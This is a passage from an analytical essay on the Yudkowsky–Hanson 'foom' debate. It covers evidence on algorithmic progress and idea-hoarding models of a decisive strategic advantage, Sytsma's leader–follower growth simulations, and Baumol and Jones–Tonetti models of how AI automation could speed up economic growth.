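*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most capable models, scores the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013 and puts Hanson slightly ahead. ("Foom" is their nickname for a fast, local intelligence explosion.) Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before brain copies, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson thought promising. But he had guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a mind as clever as a person's, and progress since then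 has needed vast computing power. Hanson correctly expected AI designs to converge. Most leading systems now use the same design, the transformer, so an improvement that one laboratory finds will usually work in another's systems.

Some readers disputed the scoring. One objected that two language models still can't exchange what they know, except when one trains on the other's output. That exception is large, because Davidson expects such training to be one way rivals catch up. Another reader gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting general-purpose designs and an early arrival of AI, and gave Hanson one for expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their work to the world. Yudkowsky has said that even he was surprised by how little complexity a general system needs, and that AI might therefore become very capable through scale alone, before any explosion began.

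Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of training compute, methods shared across the field, and methods particular to one company. The best models' training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, while better shared methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Company secrets accounted for 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models, and helped most with making small models efficient.

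Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. This is strong evidence against a tiny project taking over the world, because it would first have to buy an enormous number of chips, but much weaker evidence against a giant firm that already has them. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research themselves, and about a third to a half of the variation between models remains unexplained. Some of that variation could come from secrets that a company discovered partway through the period.

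The evidence on lumpiness is more favorable to Yudkowsky. By an earlier estimate, improved methods made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and retraining it. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and two changes produced 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text.

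But neither change let one project pull ahead of the others. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the better balance in 2022, so everyone could use them. A small project would also have gained less from the transformer than a large one. The transformer's advantage over the older design rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the experimenters raised the performance target, and they estimate that it was 77-fold at the amounts of compute in use in 2017. The figures for large models are extrapolations from models thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. The history therefore supports Yudkowsky on the size of insights and Hanson on how they spread. But a company that found something as important as the transformer today might well keep it secret.

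It is hard to say how often that will happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls sudden large improvements in AI methods rare but possible, and warns that a breakthrough might take years to bring benefits because developers would have to make it work with existing hardware and software.

The self-improvement loop is also weaker so far than Yudkowsky's scenario requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a rough calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. For progress to accelerate without extra people or chips, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimated gain is about 9 percent since the arrival of AI coding agents, though it has been rising.

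If the loop becomes strong enough, one project might out-invent the world without a great new insight. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Davidson suggests that only "double digits" of top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an AI as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies. It would have more first-rate researchers than everyone else combined, which Hanson thought no small project could achieve. It would keep that advantage only until someone else had a similar AI.

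A rival might not take long to catch up. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, points out that if each model helps to train the next, a rival can use the leader's latest model to train a successor without paying for all the earlier generations. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep its best models to itself or find some way to stop them from helping competitors.

### Hoarded ideas

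Hanson's objection assumes that a secretive project has only its own ideas. Kokotajlo pointed out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that such a project can also use everyone else's published ideas. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. Even then, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

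In his model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and ten rivals have hoarded 50 each. Together, the rivals have hoarded five times as many ideas as the leader, but none of them can use the others' hoards. The leader therefore works with 1,100 ideas and each rival with 1,050. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's advantage over each rival grows, even though it discovers far less than the rest of the world combined.

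The rivals could respond by pooling their secrets. If no two of them had kept the same idea secret, they would have 1,500 between them. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short online post, suggests that if the top laboratories stopped publishing, their combined insights might produce a much better model than any one of them could train alone. Kokotajlo expected such alliances to be difficult. He thought that AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and that a large alliance would struggle to stop its secrets leaking to the leader.

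He used history to estimate how large a lead would be decisive, and guessed that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. Thirty years' worth of progress would take 3 years if progress became 10 times faster, and just under four months if it became 100 times faster. He thought leads of about a year were normal for technology projects, so a decisive lead no longer seemed far-fetched to him.

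The leader would still have to keep its secrets for that long. Kokotajlo thought it could because, as he later told Davidson, leaks and spying would not speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo imagined a leading company whose lead shrinks from a year to six months, and he equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But by his own multiples of 10 to 100, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of 30.

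Secrecy also costs money, and Christiano thought a project that refused to sell its technology would fall behind those that sold theirs and reinvested the profits. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies often run for years on investors' money. But if AI doubled the economy every year, investors who stayed out of the boom would soon be poor compared with those who joined it. In three years, a fixed budget would shrink to an eighth of its original share of the economy. The leader might avoid this by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

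### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in clock time with a lead in ideas, which is the number of useful ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, 90 hoarded ideas put the leader three years ahead. If AI speeds up research so that the follower gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put the leader only about four months ahead.

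He had accounted for faster progress shortening the lead needed to be decisive, but had overlooked that it also shortens the lead the leader actually has. At the old rate of 30 ideas a year, the 30-year lead he considered decisive amounts to 900 ideas.

| Ideas the follower gains per year | Clock-time lead from 90 hoarded ideas | Clock-time lead from 900 hoarded ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 30 years |
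| 300 | about 4 months | 3 years |
| 3,000 | 11 days | about 4 months |

A leader with 90 unshared ideas has only a tenth of the number it needs for a decisive lead, however fast research moves. Faster research brings it closer only if that stock of ideas grows.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them keeps growing, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leading project gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same amount of time ahead, as with the two separate economies in Davidson's equation.

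Real projects publish a good deal. Kokotajlo considered a leader that gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public sources and discovers the other 10 percent itself. Public ideas help its rivals equally, so when research speeds up, the leader's lead in ideas grows slightly but its lead in time shrinks a lot. For example, suppose the leader starts 90 ideas ahead of its closest rival, which was a three-year lead at the old pace. Research has since sped up, and 270 new ideas now become public every year. The leader adds 30 secret ones, and the rival adds 20. After a year the leader is 100 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 290 ideas a year, so it is only about four months behind. At that rate the leader would need about 80 more years to build a lead of 900 ideas.

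*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how AI trained on small budgets could catch up with the frontier. In this model, companies can slow the catch-up by keeping innovations to themselves, but it still happens in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. However, a leader that could use a temporary advantage quickly would not need to prevent others from catching up for ever.

Kokotajlo still thinks a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did enough of the strategically relevant research. He suggests that 30 percent would probably be enough if the company had that share at the start of a transition lasting several years. In the example, the leader would then discover 90 secret ideas a year while 210 became public. If the rival still found 20 of its own, the gap would grow by 70 a year and reach 900 in about 12 years. If everyone's research became ten times faster again,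 it would take little more than a year. At that faster pace, a leader with only 10 percent of the research would still need eight years.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought a company was more likely to gain control of the US government, through lobbying and activism backed by advanced AI, than to go to war with it.

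### Does power depend on ideas or on time?

When Kokotajlo published his correction, one reader asked whether the power to take over the world might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his model "a bit janky". His original scaling already implied this, because if the decisive lead falls from 30 years to 3 when research becomes ten times faster, it still contains 900 ideas. He suggested looking for historical evidence that the number of years needed had fallen proportionally as invention sped up.

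If power does depend on ideas, slow spying helps the leader. If every secret leaks after exactly one year, the leader's secrets are always its own discoveries from the past year, so it holds 30 if it finds 30 a year and 300 if it finds 300. Kokotajlo agreed that leaks will probably not speed up as much as research. He concluded that a decisive advantage is probably more likely with AI than it was in the past, but he was unsure whether slow leaks would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in calendar time.

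Counting ideas treats them as equal, but some are worth far more than others. A leader whose only secret was the transformer would have been further ahead than one with dozens of small improvements. If one secret can be worth hundreds of others, Yudkowsky's scenario is possible in Kokotajlo's model too, with a very small hoard. But taking over the world probably requires many different abilities. Kokotajlo thought different projects might make sudden progress in different abilities, so that the jumps averaged out and no project got far ahead overall.

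New ideas also add to military power, as they do to economic growth, only as fast as a country can build the things they make possible. A country that is four months ahead might design far better weapons than its rival has. If it needs ten years to replace its army's equipment, it will have replaced only about 3 percent by the time its rival has the same designs. If robots can do the work in four months, it will have replaced all of its equipment by the time its rival begins.

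## A model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

Putting new ideas to use takes chips and machines. A country that earns more from its ideas can buy more of both, and it may also learn to build better AI by using AI widely. In his RAND study of decisive economic advantage, Sytsma models these links with equations for a leader and a follower, each either a country or a bloc. He gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, lets it fade, and works out whether the gap then closes or widens.

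### Four gaps between the leader and the follower

Sytsma compares the two blocs by the gaps between them in technology (Δx), deployment (Δz), hardware (Δh) and capital (Δκ). Technology means how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or a machine does the work. Deployment means how much AI labour the economy uses for each human worker. Hardware covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and capital covers all other machines and buildings.

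A bloc can close one of these gaps without closing the others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out that such efficiency gains can close the technology gap but leave the deployment and hardware gaps open.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 1.4 means about four times as much. The gap in income per person, Δy, follows from the others:

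Δy = 0.3 × Δκ + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If better technology suddenly doubles what each worker in the leading bloc can do, income per person rises by about 62 percent at once, and doubles only when the bloc has built enough machines and buildings to match. Sytsma runs the model with "fast" capital, which adjusts immediately, and with "slow" capital, which a bloc has to save up for. If a tenth of its capital wears out each year, a bloc with slow capital needs about ten years to close half the remaining gap.

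### How the gaps change

Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if that is positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, and they fade towards zero once it ends. After that, the outcome depends only on the other coefficients.

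| Coefficient | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Below zero, closes the technology gap as the follower copies the leader. Above zero, widens it as better AI speeds up AI research. | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Closes the deployment gap as the leader runs out of new uses for AI and the follower adopts it | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
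| β | Improves the leader's technology as it learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Increases deployment as better technology makes AI more useful | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Turns extra income into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Holds deployment back when it runs ahead of hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years if nothing else affects the gap. The first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh because the leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

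Hardware counts as scarce in this model whenever the leader is further ahead in deployment than in hardware, regardless of how many chips either bloc has. If both had the same enormous number of chips, any lead in deployment would still run into the hardware limit.

The evidence behind the ranges varies widely. Sytsma bases λz on how quickly smartphones spread, and λh on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a percent of GDP, roughly what the world spends on cloud computing today, to 10 percent, the level of a wartime effort. He has no evidence for β and ρ, so he allows anything from no effect to a very strong one.

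### When a lead grows by itself

If λx is above zero, a technology gap widens by itself and the other feedbacks widen it further, so the blocs always diverge. Sytsma identifies this case with an intelligence explosion.

If λx is below zero, the technology gap would close by itself, but two loops can still keep it open. Take the case of ample hardware first. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, because at that size the push from better technology just balances the follower's catching up. A deployment gap of 1 can likewise sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies the gap by βρ/(λxλz). If this number is above 1, each round sustains a larger gap than the one before, so the blocs diverge when:

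βρ > λxλz

The leader uses its AI more, learns more from using it, and then has better AI to use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel or the deployment flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, extra deployment achieves nothing until the leader has more hardware to run it on, so the loop has to go through income. Better technology raises income, the leader spends some of that income on hardware, and the hardware lets it run and learn from more AI. With fast capital, the income gap is now Δx + Δh, and a technology gap of 1 sustains a hardware gap of μ/|λh + μ|. The same reasoning gives:

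βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A hardware shortage can protect the leader, forming a hardware moat, if the leader can afford to relieve its own shortage faster than the follower can. Slow capital accumulation delays either kind of divergence but can't stop it.

Sytsma illustrates the conditions with a "stable gap" scenario, where λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the blocs diverge. With scarce hardware, βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015), so they converge.

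With these values, hardware would soon run short. If it stayed ample, the deployment gap would grow to about three times the hardware gap, and that growth makes hardware scarce in this model. The leader then enters the converging case, but the gap eventually takes about 32 years to halve. Over two decades it therefore looks almost permanent, even though it is temporary in the model.

The next table applies both tests to this scenario and to three others from the study.

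| Scenario | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Outcome after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Back to parity |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | A lasting but limited lead |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Divergence |
| Intelligence explosion (λx = 0.1) | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Rapid divergence |

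Neither condition includes the size of the head start. In these equations, the coefficients determine whether a lead, small or huge, grows without limit or disappears.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above, with every value equally likely. He ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital. Each run covered 20 simulated years.

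| Head start | Converging, fast capital | Converging, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The share of runs that converge stays near 20 percent whatever the head start, as the conditions imply. A longer head start only lets more of the diverging runs reach a 100-fold gap in time. The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, diverge so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income per person is on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

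A 100-fold gap within 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the blocs had equal populations, the leader would then produce 99 percent of their combined output. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold would add only about one percentage point to the share of runs that count, because a gap that reaches 50-fold is widening so fast that it soon reaches 100-fold.

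Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology (λx above zero). Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat. Only 2 did so through the flywheel alone, because a leader whose deployment grows fast enough to drive the flywheel usually runs short of hardware. With self-reinforcing technology, the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years, though some runs took only three. Sytsma gives 14.5 years for the other runs.

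He also tested whether the follower could still prevent this once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its building of new hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Follower's response at a 5-fold gap | 100-fold gap avoided by year 20, λx above zero | 100-fold gap avoided by year 20, λx below zero |
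|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, since strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial when both start equally late.

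Another major reason late action fails against self-reinforcing technology is that Sytsma assumed the policies have small effects. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can end the self-reinforcement only in runs where λx started below 0.06, about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do far better, if one exists. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person might struggle to impose any of these policies unless it or its partners made something the leader could not do without.

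### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Since 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps involve a positive λx, the results depend heavily on how often λx is positive. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so by assumption a technology lead reinforces itself in 62.5 percent of the runs. All of those runs diverge, so no more than about 37.5 percent of runs could have converged, however strongly the follower catches up in the rest.

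About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or roughly 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. Overall, 51 percent of runs reached that gap. The share would have been about 24 percent if a quarter of the draws had been positive instead of five-eighths, and about 13 percent if a tenth had been.

The 5 percent is uncertain too, because it depends on β and ρ, the two coefficients that no evidence supports. At their average values of 0.5, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value λxλz can take when λx is negative. The flywheel condition therefore holds in most draws, and the runs that converge do so mainly because hardware is scarce.

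### Where the upper limit for λx comes from

Sytsma built the 0.50 from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they asked what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They estimated that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. This is a compromise between two trends. The efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months, while the cost of running them halves in under four, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. As a "ballpark figure", they suggested that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

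Sytsma converts this into a limit for λx as follows:

λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Doubling every six months is a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. He puts the speed-up from automation (m) between 3 and 6, and uses 4. He assumes that half of software progress improves technology across the economy (s = 0.5), and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounds down.

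He supports the two fractions with evidence that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of recent improvements in AI. That evidence is relevant to s but not to θ, which is how much the follower fails to copy. Choosing a value for θ therefore assumes much of what the model is supposed to help settle. If θ were an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half the draws would be positive.

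The other inputs could move the limit a long way in either direction. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the initial speed-up from full automation between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. A speed-up of 8 would raise the limit to about 1.2 and make 80 percent of the draws positive. The AI Futures Project reports Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI speeds up coding 2-fold today, and coding is only part of research. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. If software were improving at a tenth of the assumed pace, the limit would be about 0.05, and one draw in seven would be positive.

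The formula also treats two kinds of growth as the same. It gives a fixed difference of 0.53 a year between the growth rates of the leader's and the follower's technology. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so with λx at 0.5 the difference in growth rates rises as the gap does. The two differences match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 20 times as good, a λx of 0.5 makes the difference about 1.5 a year, nearly three times what the formula supports.

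A fixed difference of 0.53 would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years. But if the follower automated its own research one year after the leader and got the same speed-up, the difference would last one year and leave the leader's technology only about 1.7 times as good as the follower's. The model holds λx constant for 20 years, which in effect assumes that the follower never automates its research on equal terms.

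### How likely is self-reinforcing progress?

In Eth and Davidson's paper, whether progress keeps speeding up depends on a number called r rather than on the size of the initial speed-up. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Suppose AI researchers must write 2 papers to double their own efficiency, which lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, twice the workforce must do three times the work, so it takes 50 percent longer than the first. If the next doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 25 percent less time than the first, and the one after that is faster again if the pattern continues.

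Past research on image recognition gives an r of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised the general estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements not captured in such figures, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. Even with an r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times more efficient in the first year.

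Later estimates are close to these. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60 percent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would limit progress.

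The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has two requirements. AI has to learn new research tasks fast enough, and it has to need less computing power for the tasks it can already do. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow the work. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to be spread across more and more of them. The return on efficiency has to exceed 1, and its estimated value is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements hold in 49 percent of the simulations.

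These estimates make an intelligence explosion driven by software alone roughly as likely as not, once AI does enough of the research. A positive λx also requires the leader's technology to keep pulling away from the follower's for long enough to matter, despite copying, spying and the follower's own automation. The 62.5 percent therefore looks too high, though nobody has good evidence for a particular lower figure.

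An explosion would also end eventually. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls to zero as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of computing power allows. They give about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would pack at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would pack in ten. That could give a leader an enormous temporary advantage, but this differs from a gap that reinforces itself at the same rate for two decades.

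### Catch-up that grows with the gap

With a constant positive λx, the gap soon becomes larger than any real economy could produce. If the leader's technology starts out 28 percent better than the follower's and λx is 0.25, the middle of the positive range, then even without the other feedbacks the leader's technology is 100 times as good after about 12 years and about eight quadrillion times as good after 20. The model's long-run figures can therefore show at most whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

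In a footnote, Sytsma suggests a more realistic version of the model, in which the follower catches up faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy and copying saves it more work. Fewer runs would then diverge, and those that did would settle at a gap that is "very large, but finite".

The final size of the technology gap depends on how strongly catch-up responds as the gap widens. Suppose λx starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.05 each time the gap in logarithms rises by 1. The gap stops growing when λx reaches zero, at a ratio of about 150 to 1. If λx falls by 0.1 each time, the gap stops at about 12 to 1, and if it falls by 0.25, at less than 3 to 1. The leader might dominate at 150 to 1 but would only be richer at less than 3 to 1. Catch-up may respond only weakly because, as Kokotajlo commented on the Forethought essay, people leak and spy at human speed however fast the leader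 advances. The response would be stronger if a follower could buy the leader's products or train on its models' answers.

### Other countries, trade and human workers

The model contains only two blocs, so whatever the follower loses counts as the leader's gain. Sytsma acknowledges that he leaves out third parties and alliances, which could change the outcome. Suppose the leader and the follower each begin with a quarter of world output and the same population, and the leader becomes 100 times as rich as the follower. If the rest of the world only keeps pace with the follower, the leader ends up with 97 percent of world output. If the rest of the world keeps pace with the leader, by buying or copying its AI, the leader ends up with 33 percent. The leader's output is far larger than the follower's in both cases, but it exceeds everyone else's combined only in the first.

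The two blocs produce the same single good, so they do not trade with each other, whereas Davidson's argument that larger economies may grow faster depends largely on who trades with whom. Sytsma notes that a follower could benefit from importing the leader's AI-intensive products, although it might then have less reason to develop its own. Assuming a single good also leaves out differences between industries, although AI may be much more useful in some than in others.

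The last large assumption is that AI replaces human workers perfectly, so a bloc can always increase output by adding more AI labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. He finds that imperfect substitution reduces the effect of deployment while people still do much of the work, but that this reduction disappears as AI labour becomes abundant. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage remains possible.

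By his own formula, the weakening disappears only if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose a leader has 100 AI workers per person and a follower has one, and each AI worker is as productive as a human. With perfect substitution, the leader has about 50 times as much effective labour per person as the follower. The ratio falls to about 30 with an elasticity of 2, and to only about 2 with an elasticity of 0.5. In that last case, even a million AI workers per person would hardly raise the ratio, because the work that only people can do limits output. The leader could still pull ahead through better technology, which in this model raises the productivity of human and AI workers equally, but it could gain very little by deploying more AI.

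## Models in which some sectors speed up and others do not

Sytsma's model leaves out differences between industries. The standard account of what happens when some industries improve much faster than others is Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which set out to explain why city governments, universities and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. Its reasoning also implies that a country could lead the world in its fastest-growing industry and still fall behind other countries overall.

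### Baumol's two sectors

In a factory, output per hour of work can keep rising, because nobody who buys an air conditioner cares how much labour went into it. In teaching or live music, the labour is what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and Baumol doubted that audiences would welcome an attempt to cut it. He therefore split the economy into a fast sector and a slow one, with labour as the only input:

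slow sector's output = a × its workers

fast sector's output = b × its workers × e^(rt)

Here a and b are constants, t is the number of years, and r is the yearly growth in what a fast-sector worker produces. Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together, and Baumol assumed that they rise at the rate r. In the fast sector, higher productivity offsets higher wages, so the cost of each unit stays the same. In the slow sector, each worker produces the same amount as before, so the cost of each unit rises with wages. If r is 2 percent, the cost of a concert doubles every 35 years compared with that of an air conditioner.

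Buyers may respond by giving up the slow product. Baumol noted that large stately houses had almost disappeared and that hand-worked furniture had become a luxury. But if buyers insist on having both products in the same proportions, workers must keep moving into the slow sector, and the growth of the whole economy slows:

growth rate = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

K is the number of slow-sector workers for each fast-sector worker at the start. Suppose the sectors begin with equal numbers of workers (K = 1) and productivity in the fast sector grows by 10 percent a year (r = 10 percent). The economy grows by 5 percent a year at first. After 22 years, nine in ten workers are in the slow sector and the economy grows by only 1 percent a year, even though productivity in the fast sector is still growing at the same rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

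### How far one sector can lift the whole economy

How buyers respond depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between the fast sector's product and the slow sector's. If X1 is the fast sector's output and X2 the slow sector's, the usual formula for total output is:

Y = (a1 × X1^((σ−1)/σ) + a2 × X2^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights a1 and a2 are fixed. In a competitive market, the price of each product equals what one more unit of it adds to the total, which gives:

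spending on fast product ÷ spending on slow product = (a1/a2) × (X1/X2)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the fast sector's share of spending falls as its output rises. Suppose the fast sector starts with 30 percent of spending and its output rises a thousandfold, while the slow sector's output stays the same.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the fast product relative to the slow one | Falls a million-fold | Falls 32-fold |
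| Spending on the fast product relative to the slow one | Falls a thousandfold | Rises 32-fold |
| Fast sector's share of all spending | 30% to 0.04% | 30% to 93% |
| Total output | Rises 43% | Rises 104-fold |

At σ = 0.5, a further thousandfold rise would add almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the limit for a sector with a share s of spending that becomes infinitely productive:

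output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, this is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The limit assumes that the slow sector's output stays fixed. If the fast sector no longer needed its workers, and they moved to the slow sector and were equally productive there, the slow sector's output would grow by 43 percent and the limit on total output would rise to about twice its initial level.

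Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. They put work that could be done remotely on a computer at a third of output. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly. The formula also holds s fixed, but s would rise if better AI took over tasks that it does not do today.

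### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" because they limit total output. Charles Jones had already developed the idea with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation. In their model, machines take over more tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. But the machines' products also get cheaper, which lowers that share. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

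Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. They set σ at 0.3 and simulate two futures. In one, machines improve as quickly as they have in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13 percent richer than they would have been at the old growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, nears 10 percent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

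Even in the slower scenario, where the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in this version of the model eventually climbs to 19 percent a year, though this takes far longer than a century. During the first 75 years, nobody could tell from the growth figures whether machines would eventually do every task or stop at 97 percent of them.

Their estimates have also changed a good deal between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier draft in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. The March draft has the higher figures and says that they may change too.

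### Tests on past data

To estimate how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge when machines had taken over each one. They combined the answers with official statistics and concluded that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's had at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines in the already automated tasks would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth.

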